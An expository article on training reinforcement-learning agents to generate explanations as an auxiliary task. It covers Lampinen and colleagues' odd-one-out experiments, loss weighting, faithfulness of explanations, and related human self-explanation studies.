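# Training agents to explain their behaviour in natural language, and whether it steers them toward causal features

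## What it means to train an agent to explain itself

In machine learning, an agent is a program that observes its surroundings and acts on them. Many agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which the environment returns a number, called the reward, and training adjusts the program to collect more reward. The reward carries little information, since a score of 1 after a choice shows that the choice was right but not why. Some researchers therefore also train the agent to produce a sentence explaining what it did. They hope this pushes the agent toward features that keep working in new situations.

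Training an agent to explain itself raises two questions. The first is whether the training changes what the agent relies on when it acts, and the second is whether its explanations are true, either of the world or of the agent. It is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other. An agent could become much better at its task through this training and still misdescribe its own reasons.

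### The odd one out

Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022) tried the proposal on a simple task in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*. An agent stands in a nine-by-nine-tile room with four objects, each with a colour, a shape, a texture and a kind of position (in a corner, for example). One object is unique along one of these dimensions. It might have horizontal stripes while the other three are checkered, and two objects share each colour, shape and kind of position. Because of these pairs, an agent that compares only three objects cannot tell which is odd. The agent chooses an object by walking onto it, and receives a reward of 1 for the odd one out and 0 for any other.

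After choosing an object, the agent has to produce a reward explanation, a sentence giving the features that made the choice right or wrong. If it chose the striped object, the target sentence is "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped". If it chose wrongly, the sentence lists all the features that the object shares with others, for example "Incorrect because other objects are red horizontal-striped triangles or in-the-corner". The agent also practises property explanations, which come before the choice and give the task-relevant properties of the object in front of it, such as "This is a red horizontal-striped triangle in-the-corner". The program that runs the room writes the target sentences as the agent moves about. The agent never reads them as input, earns no reward for matching them, and doesn't need them after training.

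Lampinen and colleagues count a string as an explanation if it links the situation, the agent's behaviour and the abstract structure of the task. "The oven is silver" would not count unless the oven's colour mattered to the task. They admit that the boundary is vague, and a mere description of an object counts only because they read the definition generously.

After training, agents that also learned to produce the sentences chose correctly 91 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for agents that learned from reward alone. In a three-dimensional version of the room, the figures were 93 and 30 per cent, and guessing among four objects would be correct 25 per cent of the time.

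Most of the vocabulary of the subject fits into this room. The policy is the part of the agent that turns what it observes into actions; formally it is a probability π(a | h) for each action a, given the history h of what the agent has observed so far. Producing the sentence is an auxiliary task, an extra prediction that the agent learns alongside the policy. A separate output module, the explanation head, generates the words from the same internal state that the policy reads. This common state is the shared representation, and it is the route by which the explanation task can affect behaviour. Training minimises a sum of two terms:

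L = L_policy + λ · L_explanation

L_policy is the ordinary reinforcement-learning objective, L_explanation grows as the head gives the teacher's words a lower probability, and λ sets the weight of the explanation term. Training on both terms changes the shared layers. To output "horizontal-striped", the head needs those layers to encode stripes, and the policy can then use that information too, though the formula doesn't require it to.

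Reward often doesn't determine which feature an agent learns to use. In another version of the task, the target is unique in colour, shape and texture. These features are confounded, meaning that they always occur together in training, so an agent could earn full reward using any one of them. Agents trained without explanations tended to rely on colour, which is easier for their visual networks to learn than shape or texture. Colour here is a shortcut feature, one that is easy to learn and predicts reward well in training but poorly elsewhere. Language-model agents also use shortcut features. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes agents that are more likely to call a tool when a question contains an irrelevant cue, such as searching the web for a mathematics problem. The agent can ignore the search results, answer correctly and still get full reward, so the reward does little to discourage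 the unnecessary search.

To find out which feature an agent uses, researchers need an out-of-distribution test, which puts the agent into kinds of situations that training did not contain. This experiment uses a deconfounded test, in which one object has the odd colour, another the odd shape, a third the odd texture and the last nothing odd, so the agent's choice shows which feature it uses. Agents whose training explanations had mentioned only texture picked the oddly textured object 86 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for agents trained with the same rewards but no explanations.

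An intervention sets a variable from outside to distinguish its effects from correlation. In the hardest version of the task, only one dimension earns reward in each episode, and the agent gets a magic wand that can change the colour, shape or texture of one object per trial. If it makes an object striped, picks it up and receives a reward, it learns that texture is a causal feature in that episode, meaning that changing the texture changes the outcome. It could not have learned this by watching objects whose features were confounded. Researchers can also intervene to study the agent, by repainting an object and checking whether the agent then walks somewhere else.

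### Three arrangements

"Training an agent to explain itself" can mean at least three different set-ups, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the others.

In the odd-one-out experiments, a teacher writes the explanation and the agent learns to predict it. A set of slides by Lampinen and colleagues marks the agent's sentence as a prediction by putting the words "The teacher will say" in front of it. Nasir, James and colleagues (2026) use the same arrangement in *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent predicts a templated account of where it is, what the goal and current subgoal are, whether its last action helped, and what it is carrying. The policy never receives this text as input. The simulator fills in nearly all the blanks, but the word "closer" or "farther" comes from the agent's own running estimate of future reward, so the template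 mixes statements about the world with a statement about the agent.

Alternatively, the agent writes text before it acts and conditions its action on what it wrote. This is common in robotics, where a vision-language-action model is a pretrained image-and-text model that developers have trained further to output robot actions. Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, study policies of this type that generate an embodied chain of thought, meaning text about plans, objects and movements, ahead of each action. An odd-one-out agent built this way would write something like "the striped object is unique, it is in the left corner, move left" and only then take a step. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, write the difference as a matter of order. When the text comes first,

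p(text, action | observation) = p(text | observation) · p(action | text, observation)

and an error in the text can pass into the action. When the action comes first,

p(action, text | observation) = p(action | observation) · p(text | action, observation)

and the sentence arrives too late to spoil the choice it describes. What the sentences contain does not settle which arrangement one has. Chen and colleagues took the same reasoning text that their robots could generate before acting and used it in other runs purely as an auxiliary task, with half of each training batch mapping images to text and the other half mapping images to actions.

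In the remaining arrangement, the agent reports afterwards on what influenced it. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, do this with language models. They give a model a multiple-choice question that contains a hint, run it again without the hint, and note whether the answer changes. Then they train the model to state the result when asked how its answer would differ without the hint. This is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of how behaviour would change if a given part of the input changed. In the room with four objects, the researcher would repaint the stripes, record whether the agent still chose that object, and write the target sentence from the result. Even a teacher who knew all the rules of the room would have to run the agent to write that sentence. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that such explanations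 have no static ground truth, because whether one is right depends on the particular model's decisions and on how they change under intervention.

In most work on explanation, engineers take a finished system and produce a heat map or a sentence to help people understand it, without changing the system. Training an agent to explain itself can affect the agent too. Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022), in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, discuss explanation heads in the form of decoders, modules that learn to translate a network's internal state into something readable. An engineer can block the decoder's error signal from reaching the rest of the network, so that the output serves only its readers. Otherwise, the decoder becomes an auxiliary task and reshapes the agent. When an agent writes text before acting, it also reads that text. When a model is trained to report what influenced it,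 the training changes the model that the reports describe and grades the reports against its behaviour. This matters because, as *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) observes, language models that are simply prompted for their reasons often give plausible ones that may have no relation to the computation behind the decision.

### Origins in machine learning

Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, gave an agent extra tasks that did not involve language, such as changing the pixels in each part of its view and predicting the next reward, to improve the layers it used to choose actions. In a set of 3D mazes it averaged 87 per cent of expert human performance, against 54 per cent for the basic agent. Andreas, Klein and Levine (2017), in *Learning with Latent Language*, used language as a bottleneck,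 so that their model searched for a description that fitted a few example images and then judged new images by that description. This scored 70 per cent, against 64 for a version that only predicted descriptions as an extra task. Mu, Liang and Goodman (2019), in *Shaping Visual Representations with Language for Few-Shot Classification*, reached the opposite conclusion. They used language only to shape the image representation and discarded the language module at test time, which gave 61 per cent on bird photographs, against 54 for the bottleneck and 58 with no language. They attributed the extra task's lower score in the earlier paper to a design in which only one of two image encoders had learned from the text. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, collected human explanations for a large set of sentence pairs whose labels record whether one sentence follows from the other.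 Adding the explanations to training left label accuracy unchanged at 84 per cent. A model that wrote the explanation first and chose the label from it alone dropped to about 82, though more of its explanations were correct.

### Three claims that "causal" can carry

Writers on this subject often call a feature or an explanation causal without saying what causes what. They could be making at least three claims, each with its own test.

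- The feature causes reward in the world. Change the feature and see whether the reward changes.
- The feature causes the agent's action. Change the feature and see whether the agent chooses differently.
- The explanation text causes the action. Change the text, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the agent chooses differently.

Any of them can hold while the other two fail. Suppose an agent always heads for the nearest corner, and in an ordinary episode the odd one out, a striped object, happens to be there. The head produces "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped". This is true of the world, since the object would have earned no reward without its unique stripes. But the agent would have gone to that corner whatever was in it, and the head produced the sentence after the choice, with no effect on anything else.

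A head could get the stripes right while the policy ignored them because, as Roy and colleagues explain, a decoder can recover information from the internal state that the agent may not use. The same caution applies to the claim by Nasir and colleagues that their predicted text gives a readable account of what the agent believes. Accurate text shows that the state contains the information, but doesn't establish that the agent acts on it.

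The agent that trained on confounded objects with sentences about texture alone does choose objects because of their stripes, as the deconfounded test shows. In its training rooms, however, the program first picked a target and then gave it a unique colour, shape and texture, so texture was no more the cause of the reward than colour was. In an episode where only colour determines the reward, this agent would presumably still choose the striped object and get nothing. The experiment supports the conclusion that training on the sentences changed the policy. But the sentence the agent produces on a given occasion does not affect its choice on that occasion, since it takes the same path if the explanation head is deleted after training.

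An agent's explanation can affect its actions even when the feature it mentions does not. Imagine an agent that writes "horizontal-striped" in every room, whether or not there are stripes, and has learned to go left whenever it reads those words. A different sentence would send it elsewhere, but the stripes themselves affect neither its actions nor its reward. This example is artificial, but one real robot policy comes close to it. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) examines DeepThinkVLA, a vision-language-action model that writes out its reasoning before it moves. Removing the reasoning changed the action in 18.6 per cent of cases, and replacing it with gibberish changed the action in 22.2 per cent, so the text has some influence. But the changes did not go in the intended direction, and the robot succeeded 89 per cent of the time with correct reasoning, 90 per cent with gibberish and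 91 per cent with no reasoning.

Other models depend far more on their text. When Lin and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with incorrect reasoning but kept the image the same, its score on navigation decisions fell from 72 to 12 out of 100. This drop shows that the text affects the model's actions, but not whether the text identifies anything that success depends on.

Roy and colleagues use two terms for the stricter question of whether an agent's actions match its explanations. An explanation is correlationally faithful to the degree that the agent behaves consistently with it. It is causally faithful to the degree that, if someone replaces it with a different explanation, the agent behaves consistently with the replacement. An explanation from a head that feeds into nothing can be correlationally faithful but not causally faithful. DeepThinkVLA's text does feed into the action,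 but correcting the text still did not reliably produce the behaviour the corrections described.

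## Why explaining might favour features that generalise

The idea of training agents to explain themselves comes partly from psychology. Lampinen and colleagues introduce their experiments by citing research that people often do better on new problems after explaining old ones, even without being told whether their explanations were right.

Williams and Lombrozo (2010), in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, draw on philosophers of science, some of whom hold that to explain something is to show that it is an instance of a general pattern. Saying that Bob has a cold because he caught a germ from another person places his cold under the pattern that germs pass between people and make them ill. The same pattern accounts for many other illnesses, which on this view makes the explanation better. What students say while studying partly fits this description. *The Content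 of Self-Explanations* traces their remarks on textbook examples to two sources, filling in a general principle with the details of the example and extending the example into something more general.

The argument that explaining favours features that generalise has four premises:

1. An explanation shows that the case at hand is an instance of a general pattern.
2. A pattern that covers more cases makes a better explanation.
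3. A learner who has to explain therefore looks for a broad pattern, and learns the features on which that pattern depends.
4. A pattern that covers more of the cases a learner has seen is more likely to hold in new ones.

In the odd-one-out room, "the striped object is right" fits some episodes and "the unique object is right" fits all of them, so a learner that has to explain its choices should learn to attend to uniqueness. Psychologists have also proposed that explaining helps by increasing attention, revealing gaps in the learner's understanding, or connecting new material to old. Any of these could improve learning in general, but they give no particular reason to expect a learner to prefer a broad pattern to a narrow one.

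### Experiments with people

*Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* (Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues, 1994) followed up an earlier study of eight college students working through physics examples. The four who later solved more problems (82 per cent, against 46) had given about fifteen explanations per example, and the other four about three. Stronger students may simply explain more, so to test whether explaining itself helps, the researchers asked 14 eighth-graders to explain each of the 101 sentences in a passage on the circulation of the blood. Ten others read the passage twice. Scores rose by 32 percentage points among the explainers and 22 among the others from a test before reading to one afterwards. On the harder questions the gains were 22.6 and 12.5 points, a difference of about 1.1 standard deviations, calculated from the reported test statistic. One of these questions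 was why the pulmonary vein has no valve, which the passage doesn't state.

The explainers also spent longer on the text, about two hours on average compared with just over one for the other group. At 22 places, an experimenter asked only the explainers what a part of the system was for. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra time and questions. Chi and colleagues also did not set out to test whether explaining favours broad patterns. They thought it helped students combine the text with what they already knew. For example, one student worked out that the septum, which divides the heart, must be "like a wall" that stops the blood from mixing.

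Williams and Lombrozo tested the claim about broad patterns directly, using pictures of eight invented robots, four called glorps and four called drents. Three of the four glorps had square bodies and three of the four drents had round ones, so participants could classify 75 per cent of the robots correctly by body shape. All the glorps had pointy feet and all the drents had flat ones, so participants could classify all eight correctly by their feet. The foot pattern was harder to notice because no two robots had the same foot shape. Participants could see each robot's category while they studied. Some explained why a robot might be a glorp or a drent, and others did a comparison task. Afterwards, everyone said how they thought glorps and drents differed.

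| Comparison task | Participants | Found the foot rule after explaining | Found it after the comparison task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing the robots | 150 | 35% | 8% |
| Thinking aloud | 240 | 40% | 13% |
| Studying freely | 120 | 28% | 13% |

In the first experiment, only 14 of the 75 people who explained the robots settled on body shape, the first thing most people notice, compared with 40 of the 75 who described them. Explaining could easily have had the opposite effect, because earlier research had shown that people who explain why a hypothesis is true come to believe it more, so the explainers might have become attached to body shape. The describers mentioned feet more often, but they tended to name the particular shape, such as a triangle, while the explainers used more words that could apply to several shapes, such as "pointy". The explainers were also better at sorting robots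 with foot shapes they had never seen, though the describers remembered most of the original robots better.

In the second and third experiments, everyone knew that a sorting test was coming, so the request to explain was probably not just a hint to look for a rule. Attention to the exceptions didn't account for the result either. Of 60 people who thought aloud about the two robots that broke the body rule, 8 found the foot rule, compared with 26 of the 60 who explained the same two robots. *Explanation Supports Hypothesis Generation in Learning* reports that, in another category-learning task, explaining made people more likely to think of the right rule in the first place. Still, most explainers in each robot experiment missed the foot rule.

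In *Explaining prompts children to privilege inductively rich properties*, Walker, Lombrozo and colleagues (2014) came closer to testing causal features than the experiment with feet and bodies, which were just labels for invented categories. An inductively rich property is one that supports many useful inferences, and their main example is an object's power to make something happen. They showed 108 children aged three to five a box that played music when an experimenter put certain blocks on it. In each set of three blocks, the first made the box play, another looked identical to it but did nothing, and the last looked different but also worked. The experimenter asked half the children why each block had or hadn't made the box play, and asked the other half only whether it had. The experimenter then opened the first block to reveal a red pin, and asked which of the other two also had something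 inside.

Across four sets, the children who had explained chose the working block 2.98 times on average, and the others 1.61 times, a difference of about one standard deviation. In another experiment, with 108 children, the experimenter called the first block a "blicket" and asked for the other blicket. The explainers chose the working block 1.91 times on average, and the others 0.72 times, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. The explainers did not avoid the working block as the others did, but they chose it no more often than chance. Walker and colleagues also found that explaining improved children's memory for causally relevant features and worsened it for superficial ones, which a general boost to attention would not produce.

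The children were not told whether their choices were right. They also did not need a good explanation to benefit, since those who usually talked about something other than the blocks' insides still chose the working block more often than children who had not explained. Explaining did not help them discover the cause, because they had already watched each block work or fail twice. It made them more likely to use that knowledge to guess what was inside a block or what it was called.

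### Where broad patterns mislead

If explaining makes people look for broad patterns, it should do harm when a broad pattern has exceptions. Williams and Lombrozo made this point in 2010 and suggested conspiracy theories and social stereotypes as possible everyday cases. In *The Hazards of Explanation* (2013), Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder tested it by having 240 people learn to sort ten vehicles into two categories. Each vehicle had its own colour, so anyone could master the task by memorising which category each colour belonged to. Each also had a feature that suited it to a cold or a warm climate, such as heavy insulation or use on safaris. Climate predicted the category perfectly for some participants. For the rest, two vehicles broke the pattern in each round, and which two changed at random. After each guess, participants saw the correct category and then either explained it or thought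 aloud. They continued until they had sorted all ten correctly or completed 15 rounds.

When the pattern had exceptions, the explainers learned more slowly, by 0.38 standard deviations, and 52 per cent of them never sorted all ten correctly, compared with 25 per cent of those who thought aloud. When the pattern was perfect, explaining helped by 0.26 standard deviations, a difference that could be due to chance.

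A second experiment replaced the vehicles with ten people who gave to charity either often or rarely. The patterns involved age and personality, and a name and photograph identified each person. Half of the 164 participants explained each person's behaviour as they studied, while the others expected to explain it later. When the patterns had exceptions, explaining increased errors by 0.54 standard deviations. The explainers did especially badly on the people who broke the patterns, and this difference remained in the fifth and last round, even though they had seen the right answer every time.

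It is unclear how damaging these results are. The colours and names that the explainers neglected would have been useless for a vehicle or person they had never met. Explaining hurt them on the cases they were studying, but the experiments did not test entirely new ones. Williams and colleagues note that ignoring exceptions can help when observations are noisy. An agent that has to work in new rooms likewise has reason to ignore details peculiar to one room. The more worrying result is that the explainers held on to the patterns despite repeated evidence against them.

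Williams and colleagues also describe a study by Kuhn and Katz (2009) in which students who had explained causal claims were more likely afterwards to justify such claims by describing a possible mechanism. These students ignored evidence about whether the supposed cause and effect went together, even though it could have shown whether the cause was real. Williams and colleagues suggest that the students liked mechanisms because a mechanism relates the particular case to a broader regularity. If so, the same preference that led people to the foot rule also led these students to ignore the evidence.

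The human studies support the claim that explaining favours patterns that cover many cases, but such patterns need not be causal. For example, a falling barometer precedes many storms but doesn't cause them. Lombrozo and Vasilyeva observe in *Causal Explanation* that explanations often appeal to causes, and Walker and colleagues argue that causal patterns are among the most useful because they help people change outcomes as well as predict them. This gives explainers a reason to favour causes they already recognise, but Williams and Lombrozo left open whether explaining helps people discover causal patterns in particular.

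When colour, shape and texture all predict every reward, a learner looking for the broadest pattern has no reason to prefer one of these confounded features to another. Participants in the robot study, by contrast, had evidence against body shape, because two of the eight robots broke the body-shape rule.

### From people to neural networks

Some of the premises carry over to a neural network more easily than others. Two of them are standards for explanations, namely that an explanation places a case under a general pattern and that a broader pattern explains better. A teacher can write sentences that meet these standards for any learner. For example, "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped" names a feature of one object, but the word "uniquely" applies to every correct choice in the task. Whether broad patterns tend to hold in new cases depends, for both people and networks, on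 whether the training cases are representative.

The argument assumes that a learner who has to explain will look for a broad pattern, which is doubtful here. A person who is asked "why?" can think of an answer, notice that it doesn't cover two of the robots, and try another. But an explanation head only learns to match the teacher's words, so a poor explanation would serve as a training target just as well as a good one.

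A weaker version of the premise may still hold. The head has to produce "uniquely" in thousands of rooms that look different, and encoding what those rooms have in common is probably easier than memorising each one. If so, the network would learn something general as a by-product of learning to produce the word. It would be pushed to do this because the teacher uses the same words for cases that are alike in the relevant way. If the teacher grouped the cases badly, the explanations would push the network towards the wrong features.

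The human participants also started with knowledge that the first agents lacked. Adults knew the word "pointy" before they saw a glorp, and the children who talked about batteries and motors already had ideas about what makes a toy work. Participants composed their own explanations. In some experiments they learned whether their guesses were right, but nobody gave them the correct explanation to copy. Lampinen and colleagues' agents started with no language and had to learn what "striped" refers to from the teacher's sentences.

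Such an agent is more like a pupil who learns to give the teacher's answer than a person who works one out. This difference may matter, because Chi and colleagues cite a review by Webb (1989) of 19 studies of small groups learning mathematics and computer science, in which giving elaborate explanations was associated with higher achievement and receiving them mostly was not. This evidence is correlational, and the comparison is imperfect because the agent produces the teacher's explanation rather than just receiving it. Even so, the benefits of working out one's own explanation are only weak evidence that predicting someone else's would help.

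Lampinen and colleagues also draw on research about explanations as a form of teaching, which can show a learner which parts of a situation to carry over to the next one. The teacher's choice of what to mention can explain why sentences about texture led their agents to choose by texture, which a preference for breadth can't explain because texture covered no more cases than colour did. A pretrained language model that writes its own explanations is more like the human participants than these agents are, because it has language and some causal knowledge before the training starts.

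## Attaching the explanation task to the agent

Lampinen and colleagues' agent is a single neural network that learns to see, remember, act and produce sentences together. The explanation task's effect on the agent's behaviour depends partly on where the explanation head joins the network and how heavily its errors count in training.

### From the image to the sentence

At every step, the agent receives an image of the room. In the two-dimensional version, the image is 99 pixels square and each tile is nine pixels wide. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, converts it into a vector (a list of numbers). The first filters are nine pixels wide and move nine pixels at a time, so each position covers exactly one tile. The three-dimensional version shows the room from the agent's viewpoint and uses a deeper convolutional network.

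The vector and the reward from the previous step then go into a memory. The memory is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and it relates the current input to earlier ones. *Stabilizing Transformers for Reinforcement Learning* (Parisotto, Song and colleagues, 2019) found that ordinary transformers are hard to train by reinforcement learning and introduced a more stable version, the Gated Transformer-XL. Lampinen and colleagues use four layers of it.

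At each step t the memory outputs a vector of 512 numbers, z_t, which is the shared representation. Four heads read it:

- The policy head gives a probability to each available action.
- The value head estimates how much reward is still to come.
- The reconstruction head redraws the image the agent has just received.
- The explanation head produces the sentence word by word from a vocabulary of 1,000 words. It is a one-layer LSTM, a network that carries a running summary from each word to the next.

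In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) later used a similar agent that learned by imitating an expert. They state explicitly that its explanation head received the same input as its policy.

Training calculates how a small change to each weight in the network would affect the total error, then moves each weight in the direction that reduces it. The explanation loss, which measures the error in a sentence, depends on the weights of the explanation head, the memory and the image encoder, so it changes all of these. It doesn't depend on the policy head's weights, so it doesn't change them directly. But the policy head's input, z_t, changes whenever the encoder or memory does, and training on reward then adjusts the policy head to its new input. A different policy also takes the agent to different objects, which changes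 the sentences the teacher writes.

The teacher's explanations are never part of the input to z_t, so the policy loses no input when they stop after training. Lampinen and colleagues also tried giving the explanations to the agent as input, which would have required a teacher at test time too, but this did not help. Agents did worse when the same explanations were both input and target than when they were only the target, presumably because an agent can copy an explanation from input to output without learning anything about the objects.

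### What training minimises

In the two-dimensional task, training minimises this weighted sum:

L = L_actor + 0.5 · L_value − 0.01 · H + 1 · L_image + 0.033 · L_explanation

The first three terms make up the reinforcement-learning objective. They come from IMPALA (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018), a training system in which many copies of the agent gather experience in parallel and a central learner updates the weights.

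- L_actor = −ρ_t · log π(a_t | z_t) · (r_t + γ · v_{t+1} − V(z_t)). The last bracket compares what happened with what the value head predicted. In it, r_t is the reward, v_{t+1} is an estimate of later reward that draws on the steps that followed, γ is a number below 1 that makes later reward count for less, and V(z_t) is the prediction. If the outcome was better than predicted, reducing L_actor makes the action more likely. The copies may be acting on a slightly outdated policy, and ρ_t corrects for this. It is the action's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the outdated one, up to a fixed limit.
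- L_value = ½ (v_t − V(z_t))². This is the error in the value head's prediction.
- H = −Σ_a π(a | z_t) · log π(a | z_t). This is the entropy of the policy, which is high when the agent spreads its probability over many actions. Subtracting it from the loss keeps the agent from settling on one action too early.
- L_image is the error in the redrawn image, averaged over all its pixels.
- L_explanation = −Σ_k log p(w_k), where p(w_k) is the probability that the explanation head gives to the k-th word of the teacher's sentence.

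In three dimensions, the weight on H is 0.001, and L_image is omitted because Lampinen and colleagues had found that it made little difference.

The sentence "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped" has six words, since the vocabulary treats a hyphenated phrase as one word. An untrained head gives each of the 1,000 words a probability of about 1/1000, so each word costs ln 1000, or 6.9 nats (a nat is the unit of this loss when the logarithm is natural). The whole sentence costs

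6 × ln 1000 ≈ 41 nats, and 0.033 × 41 ≈ 1.4

The loss is a sum over words, so longer sentences add more to it. "Incorrect because other objects are red horizontal-striped triangles or in-the-corner" has ten words, and its loss starts at 69 nats, or 2.3 after weighting.

Lampinen and colleagues chose the weight so that the explanation loss would be roughly as large as the reinforcement-learning losses early in training. The reward is at most 1 and comes once per episode, while the agent has sentences to predict on many steps. At full weight, the explanation loss would have dominated the updates to the shared layers. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) describes the same problem in language agents that learn to predict the text they will see next. Its solution is to multiply the extra loss by 1 − R̄/R_max, where R̄ is the agent's average reward on a task and R_max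 is the highest possible, so that the extra task fades out as the agent succeeds. Lampinen and colleagues keep their weight fixed, but the explanation loss still shrinks as the head improves.

Two losses of equal size can affect the shared layers very unequally. *MC-DeTra* (2026), a paper on a system that detects road users and forecasts their movements, reports that one extra loss, at a loss weight of 1, affected the shared layers about a thousand times less strongly than the forecasting loss. This explained why the extra loss had seemed to do nothing. Lampinen and colleagues matched the sizes of their losses, but that doesn't guarantee that the explanation task and the reward had similar influence over the encoder and memory.

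Weights from different experiments are also hard to compare. Nasir and colleagues give their text loss a weight of 1, about thirty times the 0.033 used here, but they average the loss over 90 positions instead of summing it. On a six-word sentence, 0.033 times the sum equals 0.2 times the average, so the difference is about fivefold. Only 24 of their 90 positions ever vary, and the other 66 soon add almost nothing to the average. *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the weights during training, instead of fixing them, so that all the losses fall at the same rate.

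### The odd-one-out rooms

In the two-dimensional room the agent starts in the centre and can move one tile in any of eight directions or stay still. The objects come in 19 colours, 11 shapes, 6 textures and 4 kinds of position. An example shows why the agent has to compare all four of them:

| Object | Texture | Colour | Shape | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | striped | red | triangle | corner |
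| B | checkered | red | square | centre |
| C | checkered | blue | triangle | centre |
| D | checkered | blue | square | corner |

A is the odd one out because it is the only striped object. If the agent has seen only A, B and C, any of them could be the answer, because A is the only striped object, B the only square and C the only blue one. Seeing D rules out B and C, because D is also square and blue. If the agent has seen only B, C and D, each looks unique in some respect, but none of them is the odd one out. The agent therefore has to consider every object along every dimension.

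The agent has 128 steps to make its choice. Whenever it stands next to an object before choosing, its target is a property explanation of that object, or of one picked at random if it is next to several. After choosing, it has up to 16 more steps in which the target is the reward explanation. Agents trained without explanations had the same extra steps, so both groups spent the same time in the room. Cutting the 16 steps to one, so that the reward explanation was not repeated, slowed learning only slightly.

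The three-dimensional room replaces shape with size and gives the agent ten actions, including turning its view and grabbing. Walking into an object only pushes it, so the agent has to grab an object to choose it. A property explanation appears when the agent faces an object close enough to grab, and 25 steps are set aside for the reward explanation. The agent often can't see all four objects at once, so it has to compare some of them from memory.

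### What the agents learned

Success rates over the last 1 per cent of training, with standard deviations across runs, were as follows.

| Room | With explanations | Without explanations | Runs of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional | 91.3% ± 0.7 | 61.9% ± 2.2 | 5 |
| Three-dimensional | 92.7% ± 1.4 | 29.5% ± 0.7 | 3 |

There are few runs, but the gaps are far larger than the variation between runs. The agents in the three-dimensional tasks also used different learning rates (how far each update moves the weights), 0.00005 with explanations and 0.00002 without. Lampinen and colleagues tried several rates and found that at higher ones the agents without explanations dropped from chance performance to below chance, so the lower rate favoured those agents.

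The 62 per cent in the two-dimensional room averages very uneven results. Without explanations, the agents quickly learned to find an object in a unique kind of position, partly learned to find a unique colour, and learned almost nothing about shape or texture. If each dimension is relevant in a quarter of episodes, an agent that always solved position and colour and guessed on the rest would score 62.5 per cent. With explanations, agents learned all four dimensions.

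The easy features seem to have kept the agents from learning the hard ones. Lampinen and colleagues trained some agents in rooms where only shape or texture could be the relevant dimension. Agents without explanations made some progress in these rooms, though explanations still sped up learning considerably. When only position and colour could be relevant, agents without explanations learned just as fast as agents with them. These comparisons rest on two runs each.

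Image classifiers show a similar pattern. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) reports experiments in which either of two image features perfectly predicted the label. After training, colour was easier to recover from the network's internal state than shape, and shape was easier than texture. Networks that could use either shape or texture suppressed texture. The odd-one-out agents had a stronger incentive to learn the harder features, because position and colour did not solve every episode and ignoring the other dimensions reduced their reward.

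Property explanations mention texture and shape whether or not they matter in that episode. A head that could produce only colours and positions would therefore keep making errors, and training on those errors would keep changing the encoder even while the policy got no reward from texture.

### Evidence about the mechanism

Lampinen and colleagues found that the explanation loss fell substantially before the agents mastered the task. They take this as support for the idea that language makes the relevant abstractions easier to learn, and that the policy then builds on them. The agents learned property explanations faster than reward explanations, as one would expect, since reward explanations require more knowledge of the task's structure.

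The order fits that idea, but is weak evidence for it. The explanation head receives the right answer for every word, while the policy receives one number per episode, so the head would probably learn faster even if it didn't help the policy. Much of the early fall in the head's loss could also come from learning wording that never changes. Once the head has learned that correct choices produce "Correct because it is uniquely", only the last word is uncertain. Guessing evenly among the 40 features in the two-dimensional room would give a loss of ln 40, or 3.7 nats, which is 91 per cent below the starting loss. The head could reach that level without knowing which feature was unique. For a property explanation, learning the fixed words and guessing all four properties would reduce the loss by 82 per cent. The loss would have to fall below these levels to show that z_t contained anything about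 the objects.

Comparisons with other kinds of extra training are more informative. In two dimensions, the agents without explanations also had the reconstruction task, which requires z_t to contain enough detail to redraw every stripe, but they failed to learn texture. In two runs, agents with explanations but no reconstruction did well. So it is apparently not enough for the shared representation to contain the information. The information may also have to be in a form that the policy can easily use, which the teacher's consistent wording could encourage.

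Lampinen and colleagues also tried teaching some agents the features through reward. In half of their episodes, these agents received a word such as "red" and earned reward for choosing the matching object. This too hardly improved their learning of the odd-one-out task, even when the two tasks had separate policy heads. The researchers were surprised, and suggest that explanations work better because they refer to features in the situations where those features matter.

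The improvement must come from changes to the encoder and memory, but it is less clear what those changes are. The network might encode texture and shape more clearly, encode uniqueness itself, or remember objects better after the agent has moved away. Clearer encoding of texture and shape could be enough in two dimensions, where agents learned the task even from property explanations alone, which never mention uniqueness. Researchers could investigate this with a probe, a small separate model trained to predict a given fact from the internal state, but the 2022 experiments did not include one.

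Nasir and colleagues used probes on their own agent and measured how much data a probe needed to recover facts such as which subgoal the agent had reached. Predicting text made this information steadily easier to extract during training, while training on reward alone did not. But the text-predicting agent also solved tasks that the other agent could not, so the information may be easier to extract partly because the agent was more successful. Toquebiau and colleagues provide more direct evidence that describing helps an agent even when nobody uses the description. They trained teams of agents to hunt prey on a grid, and some of the agents also learned to describe where the prey was. Agents that learned to describe but could not send messages did better than agents that neither learned to describe nor sent messages.

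The benefit also seems to depend on how well agents learn from reward alone. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) describes agents also trained to predict the true hidden state of their environment. This added almost nothing on simple problems, where the agents had already learned to track that state from reward, and it helped more where the basic method failed. In Nasir and colleagues' 60 tasks, predicting text made no difference on the easiest group. It improved results on every task in the second group and on 40 per cent of those in the third, but agents couldn't solve the hardest tasks with or without it. Explanations likewise added nothing in the odd-one-out rooms where only position and colour mattered. These results don't give a rule for predicting when an extra task will help, and *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that theory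 doesn't guarantee that one will.

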